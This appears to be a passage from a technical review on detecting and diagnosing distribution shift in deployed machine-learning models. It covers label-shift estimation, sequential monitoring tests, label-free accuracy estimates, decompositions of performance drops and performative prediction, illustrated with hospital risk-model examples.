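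Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, show how ignoring this uncertainty affects prediction sets, which are lists of possible classes that should include the right one 90% of the time. When they built the sets from estimated ratios, using 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled cases, the sets included the right class noticeably less often. To fix this, they compute a confidence interval for every entry in the confusion matrix and every output frequency, then use linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each ratio that is compatible with all the intervals.

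In the two-class example, suppose the sensitivity could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, the false-positive rate from 3% to 7%, and the new positive rate from 27% to 34%. The prevalence could then range from 23% to 38%, and the corrected value of a 0.40 score from 0.64 to 0.78. These ranges account only for sampling error and still assume label shift.

The equations can give an impossible answer. If the positive rate fell to 4%, below the false-positive rate of 5%, the estimated prevalence would be −1.2%. Lipton and colleagues set negative ratios to zero, since they can arise by chance when a class is rare. In a large sample, however, a negative ratio is evidence that the label-shift assumption doesn't hold. They also note that correcting a model when nothing has changed can make it worse, so they suggest first testing whether the outputs have changed.

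### The same outputs from a failing model

There is no such warning at a positive rate of 30.5%, but like the rise in coughing at the clinic, this rate could have more than one cause. Suppose prevalence stayed at 10% but the false-positive rate rose from 5% to about 24%, perhaps because a new X-ray machine produces hazier images. The model would again flag 30.5% of patients (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.239).

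| | Prevalence | False-positive rate | Patients flagged | Risk if flagged | Risk if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10% | 5% | 13.5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| More illness | 30% | 5% | 30.5% | 89% | 4.3% |
| More false positives | 10% | 24% | 30.5% | 30% | 1.4% |

BBSE uses only the counts of flagged and unflagged patients, so it gives a prevalence of 30% in both of the last two rows. In the last row, that is three times the true prevalence. The correction raises the estimated average risk for flagged patients from 67% to 89%, although their true risk has fallen to 30%. It also overstates unflagged patients' risk about threefold. A hospital that relied on it would mistake a model failure for a change in the world, and would trust the model more when its alerts had become less reliable.

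A classifier's false-positive rate can rise even if the cases within each class look the same as before. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example with three classes, in which a fixed classifier mistakes a quarter of class C cases for class A but never mistakes class B for class A. Class A stays at half of all cases, while C grows from a quarter to three-eighths and B shrinks. The share of non-A cases that the classifier labels as A then rises from 12.5% to 18.75%.

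If an operator merged B and C into a single "not A" class, the two-class formula would estimate A's frequency at 55%, although it is still 50%. Keeping the three classes separate gives the correct estimate. In the pneumonia case, "no pneumonia" includes both healthy people and people with other lung diseases, and the mix may well change in winter. A hospital whose training labels distinguish these groups should keep them separate when it estimates the shift.

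Lipton and colleagues suggest a way to check the label-shift assumption. The operator reweights the labelled training cases by the estimated ratios and compares their inputs with those of the new cases. If label shift is a good approximation, the two sets should differ by no more than sampling error. Hazier images would probably fail this test, because no reweighting of the old images would reproduce the haze.

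Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a check on the inputs can sometimes rule out label shift but can't confirm it. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia and another 20% have a new illness that produces exactly the same X-rays. Then 30% of patients have pneumonia-like X-rays, and no test on the images could distinguish this from a real rise in pneumonia to 30%. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) makes the general point that nobody can verify an assumption of this kind without labels from the new population.

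### Estimating the shift by maximum likelihood

BBSE treats a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 as the same positive output, at least in its basic form. An older method uses the scores in full. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe an algorithm that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. It finds the class frequencies that make the new inputs most likely, using a technique called expectation maximisation (EM):

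1. Start with the class frequencies from training.
2. Correct every new case's scores for the current estimate of the frequencies, using the Bayes formula above.
3. Average the corrected scores to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the worked example, suppose the model gives each flagged patient a score of 0.67 and each unflagged patient 0.012, the true average risks for those two groups in training. The algorithm starts at 10%. Its first new estimate is the average of the uncorrected scores, 21%, and the next three are 27%, 29% and 29.8%. It settles at 30%, the same answer as BBSE. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood is concave, so the algorithm can't get stuck at an estimate that is only locally best.

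The method needs calibrated scores because it treats each score as a true probability. Suppose the same model were overconfident and gave flagged patients a score of 0.90 and everyone else 0.005. In the training population, 13.5% of patients are flagged and 10% are ill. The algorithm would estimate a prevalence of 13% for that same population, falsely indicating a shift.

Alexandari and colleagues remove this error by starting the algorithm from the model's average score on labelled cases it wasn't trained on, which is 12.6% here, instead of the true training frequency. The estimate then stays at 12.6%, correctly showing no change. Other errors in the scores can still distort the estimate when a real shift occurs, so the researchers also recalibrate the model on the same cases before running the algorithm.

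They compared the methods on several image collections. The table shows the median squared error in the estimated ratios for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 8,000 labelled and 8,000 new images. In this comparison, BBSE uses the model's probability for each class, not just the most likely class.

| Method and calibration | Severe shift | Mild shift |
|---|---|---|
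| EM, no calibration | 0.00795 | 0.00060 |
| BBSE, no calibration | 0.00092 | 0.00047 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00058 |
| EM, bias-corrected | 0.00022 | 0.00047 |
| BBSE, bias-corrected | 0.00104 | 0.00048 |

Without calibration, EM's error after a severe shift was almost nine times BBSE's. Temperature scaling, a popular method that adjusts the confidence of all a network's scores by one common factor, barely helped. The bias-corrected version adds a separate adjustment for each class, which brought EM's error to less than a quarter of BBSE's. After a mild shift, EM and BBSE had nearly the same error.

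EM wasn't the best method in every test. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a version of BBSE that pulls the ratios towards 1 had a slightly lower error than EM after a mild shift with 10,000 images. In a test on photographs of the retina, the researchers cut the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50%. With 1,500 images, correcting the scores with EM raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when they used bias-corrected calibration and by 2.2 points when they used no calibration.

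Garg and colleagues explain why calibration matters so much. They show that BBSE also calibrates the model implicitly, by replacing each score with the true class frequencies among all cases that received the same output. Maximum likelihood performed about as well as BBSE when they ran it on these coarser scores. They conclude that maximum likelihood's usual advantage, an error two to ten times lower in their experiments, comes from using finer scores and not from the likelihood calculation. The worked example is consistent with this, since its model had only two possible scores and both methods gave 30%.

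They also divide the error of maximum likelihood into error from the limited number of new cases, which shrinks as more arrive, and error from miscalibration, which more unlabelled data cannot remove. A hospital with thousands of new X-rays but few labelled ones for checking calibration may therefore prefer BBSE.

In all these experiments, both teams created the shifts by resampling labelled images, so each class looked the same before and after, and the label shift assumption held by construction. The results help an operator choose between methods when there is good reason to assume label shift, but they don't show how often a hospital can assume it.

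### When frequencies keep changing

The rate of pneumonia changes gradually and keeps changing. Lipton and colleagues suggest applying BBSE to a moving window of recent cases. They note that a longer window contains more cases but gives a less current estimate.

Suppose a hospital uses the model from the worked example and sees 50 patients a day. A four-day window has 200 patients and a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points, while a 40-day window has 2,000 patients and a standard error of about 1.2 points. But if prevalence rises by one point a day, the 40-day estimate will be about 20 points too low and the four-day estimate only about two. The short window is therefore better during an outbreak, but when prevalence is stable, as in a quiet summer, the long window's smaller standard error makes it the better choice.

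Researchers call this problem online label shift. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) studies a model that must keep adapting as it receives a few unlabelled cases each round. The paper measures success by dynamic regret, the total gap between the model's losses and those of the best possible model for each round. If the class frequencies can change arbitrarily every round, no method can guarantee that the average gap will shrink towards zero. The achievable guarantee depends on how much the frequencies vary over the whole period. *Online Label Shift* (2023) studies both this setting and an easier one in which the true labels arrive after each round.

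Newer methods are meant to avoid a fixed window. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, revise the estimated class frequencies after every case. They report lower errors than the best maximum-likelihood methods on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) combines an online version of EM with a prior distribution over the class frequencies, which steadies estimates based on few cases.

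All of these methods assume that each class keeps producing the same kinds of inputs. If an X-ray machine slowly deteriorates and the model flags more healthy patients each week, an automatic correction will keep raising the estimated prevalence, and every patient's score with it. A hospital could limit the damage by requiring a person to approve the estimate once it has moved beyond a set limit.

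### Small violations and mixed shifts

Real populations rarely satisfy the label-shift assumption exactly, so it matters how quickly the estimates get worse when it is slightly wrong. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, considers a new population in which a share λ of cases comes from some unknown source and the rest fit the assumption. If the model's probabilities are otherwise correct, the squared error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is at most proportional to

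λ + k log(n/k)/n,

plus a small term for the chosen level of confidence. Here n is the number of new cases and k the number of classes. The bound holds whatever the stray cases look like.

With two classes and 1,000 new cases, the second term is about 1.2%. Stray cases make little difference if they are much rarer than that, but if they are more common, they dominate the bound, and collecting more data won't lower it. The imaginary illness that mimicked pneumonia accounted for 20% of patients, so Lecestre's result offers no useful protection against it.

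Other recent work relaxes different assumptions. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) combines training data from several sources, such as hospitals, and allows a fraction of them to be arbitrarily corrupted. The remaining sources still have to match the new population. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extend the approach to continuous outcomes, such as the length of a hospital stay. They start from a guess at how the outcome's distribution has changed and then improve it. A poor guess can make the initial estimate much less precise but doesn't bias it. Their method still requires label shift to hold.

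Label shift and covariate shift can also occur together. An outbreak may make pneumonia more common while the hospital starts to invite more people with suspicious X-rays. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, analyses a class of changes that includes this one. A *factorizable joint shift* multiplies the old probability of each case by one factor that depends only on its class and another that depends only on its inputs:

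q(x, y) = p(x, y) g(y) h(x).

This is label shift if h is constant and covariate shift if g is constant. Any such change is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

This more general assumption is easier to believe, but it is too weak to give a single answer from unlabelled inputs. In the worked example, a positive rate of 30.5% is compatible with all of the following:

| What changed | New prevalence | Correct value of a 0.40 score |
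|---|---|---|
| Illness became more common (label shift) | 30% | 0.72 |
| The hospital selected more people whom the model flags (covariate shift) | 21% | 0.40 |
| Illness doubled to 20%, then the hospital selected more people whom the model flags (both) | 27% | 0.60 |

Tasche gives a similar example with a continuous outcome and a single yes-or-no input, where the frequency of "yes" rises from about 16% to 40%. Three runs of the EM algorithm from different starting points reproduced the 40% to within about 0.01 percentage points. Yet they gave visibly different distributions for the outcome, and none matched the covariate-shift answer. A close fit to the new inputs is therefore poor evidence that an estimate is right, especially when the inputs are much less detailed than the outcome.

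Tasche shows that the label-shift formula for adjusting scores is still correct, even though each class no longer produces quite the same inputs, if a covariate shift follows the label shift but leaves the class frequencies unchanged. The combined shift in the table doesn't meet this condition, because selecting flagged people raised the prevalence from 20% to 27%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) concludes that any estimate of a model's accuracy on unlabelled data depends on an assumption about the type of shift, and may be useless if the shift is of another type.

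A hospital can use a few confirmed outcomes to test a correction before relying on it. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) proposes a test for cases where labels are scarce and arrive one at a time. The operator specifies a correction in advance and checks whether the incoming outcomes are consistent with it. The test doesn't measure the size of the shift. For that, the paper still recommends methods like BBSE when there are enough unlabelled cases.

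In the worked example, checking ten randomly chosen patients whom the model flagged would usually catch the most dangerous mistake. About nine should be ill if prevalence has risen to 30%, but only about three if the false-positive rate has risen instead.

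## Finding out what changed

When a model's outputs first shift, its operators usually have many recent inputs and outputs but few labels. They can start by running tests on the inputs and outputs, and learn more as labels arrive.

### Tests on inputs and outputs

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two sets of cases would be if both came from the same distribution. Suppose a hospital compares the ages of 200 patients from before a model's release with those of 200 recent patients, and finds that the share under 50 has fallen from 40% to 25%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If the largest gap is this difference of 15 percentage points, only about 2% of random splits of the 400 ages into two equal groups would produce a gap at least as wide. At the usual 5% threshold, the hospital would conclude that the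 age distribution of its patients has changed.

For images or long patient records, an operator needs a test that handles many inputs at once. Maximum mean discrepancy, for example, compares the average similarity of cases within each group with the average similarity between the two groups. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that such tests need larger samples as the number of inputs grows, and that the choice of test can drastically affect what an operator detects.

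A statistically significant change may be too small to matter. If a hospital model's alert rate goes from 10% to 10.5%, with 100,000 patients in each period, a test will give a p-value below 0.001. Even a large change may be harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulated two classes that were easy to tell apart and cut the share of one from 70% to 30%. A model that separated the classes well before the change still did so afterwards. When the classes were closer together, label shift could raise or lower the error, depending on the class frequencies in training.

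They also gave altered images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Shifting the digits sideways was the only alteration that consistently lowered the network's accuracy, even though it looked the least harmful to a human eye. When they added fog to photographs in a similar experiment, only the thickest fog consistently lowered accuracy.

Dolin and colleagues therefore use two separate tests. The first checks whether the data have changed, and the second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, τ. If the first gives a significant result, they run the second. The first stage has to include a test on inputs and outcomes together, which needs labels. A hospital that tested only inputs could miss a change like the spread of statins.

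### Constant checking and false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. A hospital that runs a fresh test on each week's patients has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes (1 − 0.95⁵²). Podkopaev and Ramdas show that repeated checks also raise the false-alarm rate when an operator keeps adding data to one test. They set a 10% false-alarm rate, and the true rate quickly exceeded it.

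The operator could make each successive check stricter. One such correction allows a 3% chance of a false alarm on the first check and 0.03% on the tenth, which keeps the total chance across all checks to at most 5%. However, it makes real changes harder to detect because it ignores the overlap between successive checks.

Sequential tests avoid this loss by accumulating evidence that remains valid whenever it is checked. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, explain the idea as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose a model normally alerts staff to 10% of patients. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 2.8 after each patient with an alert and by 0.8 after each patient without one. At an alert rate of 10% the bet is fair, since 0.10 × 2.8 + 0.90 × 0.8 = 1,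 and by Ville's inequality the chance of the wealth ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check after every patient and raise an alarm if the wealth reaches $20.

If the alert rate rises to 25%, the wealth will typically reach $20 after about 33 patients. A rise to 15% would go unnoticed, because at that rate these stakes lose money on average. Smaller stakes, which multiply the wealth by about 1.5 after an alert and 0.94 otherwise, would detect the rise to 15% after about 245 patients. Practical methods adjust the stakes as data arrive.

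A gambler who has been losing for months will have almost nothing left when a change comes. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy, which is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any test reaches its threshold. This will eventually produce false alarms, but the average wait for one is at least 1/δ cases, where δ is the false-alarm rate of each test. A hospital that sees 50 patients a day and accepts one false alarm every 200 days could set δ to 1 in 10,000, which raises the threshold from $20 to $10,000. Detecting a rise to 25% would then take about 100 patients, or two days.

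The same methods can track a model's errors once labels arrive. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay is then shorter when the model's average loss increases more, so the most harmful changes are detected soonest.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on new cases from its outputs. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate. Another trains two copies of the model from different random starting points and uses how often they disagree as an estimate of the error rate. Both methods depend on the models still being calibrated on the new cases.

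*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled cases that it wasn't trained on. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed, say 0.72.
3. Count the share of new cases above 0.72. If it is 82%, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

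The method assumes only that the number of cases below the threshold keeps matching the number of errors, even if the model gets some of those cases right. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The researchers first calibrated the models' confidence on the original data.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected again | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
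| Satellite images from later years and other regions | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals of the same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals of new kinds within the same classes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but in the last row its estimates were still off by 11 points on average. With errors that large, an operator couldn't rely on it to detect a five-point fall in accuracy, and operators often check for a fall because new kinds of case have appeared.

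The paper proves that no method can work for every shift. If two classifiers disagree only about patients with one set of readings, the difference in their accuracy shows how often those patients are ill. A method that could estimate any classifier's accuracy would therefore reveal P(y|x) for every x, which the inputs alone don't determine. At the clinic where coughing rose to 44%, a rule that treats every cough as an infection would be right for 68% of patients after selection, 80% in an outbreak and 62% when there was smoke, but a method that uses only the coughs has to give the same estimate in all three cases.

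An operator who knows the type of shift can do better by reweighting old labelled cases, either to match the new inputs under covariate shift or by class under label shift, and measuring accuracy on them. The paper proves that ATC works in a simple model where a misleading feature becomes more or less closely tied to the outcome, but that it overestimates accuracy if the range of the reliable feature narrows. None of these methods can detect a treatment that lowers risk without altering the recorded readings.

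Newer methods try to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method by Amoukou and colleagues, who train a second model to estimate the first model's errors and monitor those estimates. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that provably detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms from harmless ones, but only under certain assumptions about how the distribution changes. These methods may produce fewer pointless alarms than a plain two-sample test, but the impossibility result still applies to them.

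*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different ambiguity. The same shift in inputs can come from new kinds of cases or from a fault in the data feed, like the mistranslated codes in QRISK2. The method reproduces each kind of change on old cases with known labels, then measures how the model performs, to estimate its current accuracy and how much repairing the data feed would help. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved both estimates.

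### Splitting a drop in performance

An operator who has some labels from the new population can measure the drop in performance directly and begin to explain it. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) that splits the drop into three parts.

Let P be the old population and Q the new one. R_P(x) is the model's average loss, such as its error rate, on old cases with inputs x, and R_Q(x) is the same for new cases. The two can be compared only for inputs that occur in both populations, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution, S, whose density is proportional to

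p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is large for inputs that are common in both populations and zero for inputs missing from either. The change in average loss is then

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The first term is the extra loss from familiar but harder cases becoming more common. The second is the loss from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, measured on inputs found in both training and deployment. The third is the loss from cases that were rare or absent in training.

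Suppose a hospital's model was trained on data from younger and older patients, none of whom had received a transplant. The hospital then starts to admit transplant patients.

| | Share before | Share now | Shared distribution | Error before | Error now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Older | 40% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Transplant | 0% | 30% | 0% | – | 40% |

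The error rate rose from 11% (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%) to 25%. For the shared mix of patients, it would be 12.5% with the old error rates and 17.5% with the new ones. Of the 14-point rise, 1.5 points therefore come from a larger share of older patients, 5 from a changed relation and 7.5 from unfamiliar patients.

Real inputs don't fall into three groups, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. With equal numbers of each, they weight every old case by the classifier's estimated probability that it is new and every new case by the estimated probability that it is old. A transplant patient is certainly new, so gets a weight of zero.

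The split helps in choosing a remedy. If the first term is largest, reweighting the existing training data may be enough. A large second term suggests that the model needs new labels or an input it lacks, and a large third term means it needs data on the unfamiliar cases.

Cai and colleagues tested this on American census data by training models to predict whether a person had a job. In one experiment, they deliberately left out education, trained on West Virginia and tested on Maryland. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. In the other two, they trained a model only or mainly on people aged 25 and under, then applied it to everyone.

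| Experiment | Harder familiar cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Trained only on people up to 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Trained mainly on people up to 25 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The figures are percentage points, with standard errors of about one point or less. In each case the largest term matched the shift the researchers had built in. Adding education brought accuracy in Maryland back to 70%. For the model trained only on young people, data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

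Reweighting the existing data raised the third model's accuracy from 69% to 80%, even though the unfamiliar-case term was more than twice as large as the familiar-case term. The training data included older people, but only rarely. Cai and colleagues concede that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary. An operator should therefore check whether the "unfamiliar" cases are missing from the old data before paying to collect more.

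Their second study examined why a popular remedy, domain-adversarial training (DANN), had failed on the task of classifying land use in satellite images. The training images dated from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. DANN makes a network learn internal features that look the same for old and new images, and Cai and colleagues applied their decomposition to those features. Compared with ordinary training, DANN reduced the accuracy lost to harder familiar cases from 2.8 points to 0.3, and the accuracy lost to unfamiliar cases from 4.6 points to 1.5. It had made the two sets of images look more alike, as intended, but the features now had a different relation to land use in the new images. The loss from this changed relation rose from zero to 5.3 points, so the total loss hardly changed, at 7.4 points with ordinary training and 7.0 with DANN.

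DISDE needs some overlap between the populations, and it works only for measures that average a loss over individual cases, so it can't be used on the error rate of the worst-affected group. The middle term can also be zero even though P(y|x) has changed, if the model's improvement for some patients cancels out its decline for others.

### Dividing a drop among causal mechanisms

A changed relation between inputs and outcomes could have many causes, and an operator may want to know which one to fix. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a drop among the separate mechanisms that generate the data. They start from a causal graph, which splits the joint distribution into one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

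P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ).

Each factor can change while the others stay the same. Zhang and colleagues reweight the old labelled cases to estimate how the model would perform if only some of the factors had changed. They then divide the change in performance among the factors using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each factor's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the factors could have changed.

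Suppose a hospital's patients have become older and a new treatment has altered their risk. The change in age alone would add 2 points to the model's error, and the treatment alone 3, but together they add 9, because the treatment matters most for older patients. If age changes first, it contributes 2 points and the treatment 7. If the treatment changes first, it contributes 3 and age 6. Averaging over the two orders gives 4 points for age and 5 for the treatment, which add up to 9. Ten factors would require evaluating 1,024 combinations, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations for large graphs.

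The graph limits which changes the method considers and affects its answer. Zhang and colleagues give an example with one input and one outcome in which a shift in the average of the cause raises the error by the same amount whether x causes y or y causes x. The increase comes from a change in the mechanism for x in the first case and for y in the second. The graph also prevents double counting. When patients get older, their blood pressure and kidney function change too, and a method that compared each input separately would attribute the error to all three.

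If the graph is wrong, the method can split a single change into several. In the coughing example, an outbreak changes only how common the illness is. Someone who drew the arrow from cough to illness would find two changes, one in how common coughing is and one in the risk of illness given a cough. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect when they reversed the arrow in a simulation. The shares still add up to the total drop, so the mistake isn't visible in the result.

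Their main case study used a public database of intensive-care records from 208 American hospitals. They trained a model to predict deaths at four hospitals in the Midwest and tested it at four in the South, with only 250 patients from the South. They also removed many older patients from the training data, to create a shift with a known cause. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age.

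Zhang and colleagues then added older patients from the Midwest to the training data. The model's score in the South improved by 10.8%, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 southern patients, alone or together with the original data, so the diagnosis also reduced the need for new labels. However, the result confirms only the share of the drop attributed to age. Nobody knows the true causes of the other 70%, and the causal graph drew on earlier work that had inferred causal links from the same database.

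The right graph can be debatable even with two variables. In a study of tumour images from five hospitals, Zhang and colleagues drew the arrow from image to label, because pathologists assign the label by looking at the image. But a tumour also causes the tissue's appearance, which suggests an arrow from label to image. Using their graph, they attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images.

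This method gives a more detailed answer than DISDE but requires more. It assumes the operator knows the graph and has recorded every variable in it. Every value in the new data must also have been possible in the old data, so the method can't handle the transplant patients.

### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled cases

Labels are expensive, so several recent methods use unlabelled cases to make estimates from a small number of labels more precise. Prediction-powered inference uses a second model to predict the missing labels and a small labelled sample to correct the bias in those predictions. Suppose the second model's predictions imply that a hospital's main model is wrong for 12% of 10,000 recent patients. Staff then check 200 of those patients, chosen at random, and find that the main model was wrong for 15% of them. The second model's predictions for the same 200 implied 11%,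 which is 4 points too low. Adding those 4 points to the original 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%.

If the second model misjudged 12 of the 200 cases, the standard error of this estimate is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 from the 200 labels alone. The hospital would need about 420 labels to get the same precision without the second model. The correction is valid for any type of shift, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of the current ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this idea to build a sequential test that limits the false-alarm rate.

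At each step, Tenzer and colleagues fit a model to a small batch of labelled cases, use it to predict the labels of unlabelled ones, and bet on whether those predictions differ from what the old conditions would produce. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor. In one simulation, the frequency of the outcome rose from 50% to 52%, and each step supplied 15 labelled cases and 30 unlabelled ones. Adding this test to existing ones made detection clearly more likely, even though the input was only weakly related to the outcome.

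Their test needs an assumption that prediction-powered inference doesn't. The operator has to assume label shift to conclude that the outcome has become more common, or unchanged inputs to conclude that P(y|x) has changed. Hazier X-rays could therefore produce a wrong result in the label-shift version, as they do with BBSE.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proposes a way to measure how large a shift is. A change in P(y|x) has no definite size where the old and new inputs don't overlap. If the old data include no transplant patients, for example, there are no old outcomes to compare with theirs. The paper therefore uses a method called optimal transport to pair each new case with similar old ones. The average distance between the paired inputs measures covariate shift, and the average difference between their outcomes measures the change in P(y|x),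 or concept shift. Multiplied by constants for how sharply the model and the loss can vary, the two measures give an upper limit on how much the model's error can rise.

Chen and Xia applied the measure to a competition to predict the heat stability of enzymes, in which thousands of entrants had struggled with unfamiliar enzyme families. The concept shift between families was large, which explains why models trained on some families failed on others. The measure is less suitable for medical risk. If 30% of patients with the same readings develop a disease, two such patients will have different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so the estimated concept shift would be large even if nothing had changed. They acknowledge this upward bias and show that its size is bounded by how unpredictable the outcomes are.

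### How many fresh labels are enough

A random sample of recent cases with confirmed outcomes shows whether the model still performs well enough, which is the most important question, and requires no assumption about the type of shift. The number of cases needed depends mainly on the size of the drop in accuracy that must be detected. For a model that used to be 90% accurate, the table gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drop with a single test at a 5% false-alarm rate.

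| Accuracy now | Drop | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 points | about 70 |
| 85% | 5 points | about 250 |
| 88% | 2 points | about 1,470 |
| 89% | 1 point | about 5,730 |

Detecting a drop half as large requires a sample roughly four times as large. These figures are based on the original 90% being known exactly. If it was measured on a test set no larger than the new sample, the hospital would need about twice as many labels.

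A test that finds no significant drop doesn't show that the model is fine. If the model is right for 88 of 100 patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 80% to 93%, so it may have improved slightly or fallen by 10 points. A hospital that wants reassurance should look at the lower end of that range.

Constant monitoring takes more labels than a single test. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm only when the lowest plausible value of the current error exceeds the highest plausible value of the original error plus a tolerance. In their simulations, 1,000 labelled cases from the original population left a margin of about 2.5 points on the original error, and they tolerated a rise of 5 points. If the same margin applied to a model with a measured error of 10%, the alarm would sound only when the lowest plausible value of the current error exceeded 17.5%. A true rise to 16% would rarely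 trigger it, however many new labels arrived. A larger original test set would reduce that margin, and it is often easier to collect before release than afterwards.

Some monitors track the average error since monitoring began, which can hide a recent failure. If a model has a 5% error rate for 9,000 patients and 20% for the next 1,000, that average is only 6.5%.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, a model that never raises an alert is 98% accurate. To estimate the share of sepsis cases that a model catches, a hospital needs patients who have sepsis, and a random sample of 250 patients would include about five. The hospital can get a better estimate by drawing separate random samples of patients with and without alerts, then weighting the results by the size of each group. It needs relatively few labels to estimate how many alerts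 are right, but far more to estimate how many cases the model missed, because those cases are scattered among the many patients without alerts.

Small samples also make it hard to detect failures in subgroups. If a group makes up a tenth of patients, a sample of 250 contains only about 25 people from it, which is too few to detect anything but a very large drop in performance. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether correct and incorrect predictions have moved to different parts of the input space, since this can reveal a local failure even when average performance is steady. They also report that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US FDA have any plan for monitoring after release.

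Labels can also take a long time to arrive. A ten-year heart risk calculator can't be fully checked for ten years, although the hospital could compare predicted and observed events after one or two. If staff treat patients because of the model's alerts, the treatment may prevent the predicted outcome and make a correct alert look false.

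## Changes that the model's own predictions cause

A hospital's model predicts a 40% risk of a complication for a group of patients, which is correct if they get no extra treatment. Staff give extra treatment to everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 30%, and this halves the risk. Of every 100 patients in the group, 20 then have the complication, so anyone comparing predictions with outcomes would conclude that the model overestimates the risk twofold.

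If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, the score falls to 20%. That is below the threshold, so staff stop treating the group and the risk returns to 40%. The next round of retraining brings the score back to 40%, and treatment resumes. In every second round, 20 of every 100 patients have a complication that treatment would have prevented.

The model appeared to fail because the treatment its scores triggered had worked. A random sample of recent outcomes is the most dependable check on other kinds of change, but it is misleading here because it measures the risk under that treatment. Recalibrating the score to match those outcomes would do the same harm as retraining.

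### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The hospital's score is self-defeating, but other performative predictions are self-fulfilling. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss on a case Z, its performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

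PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced:

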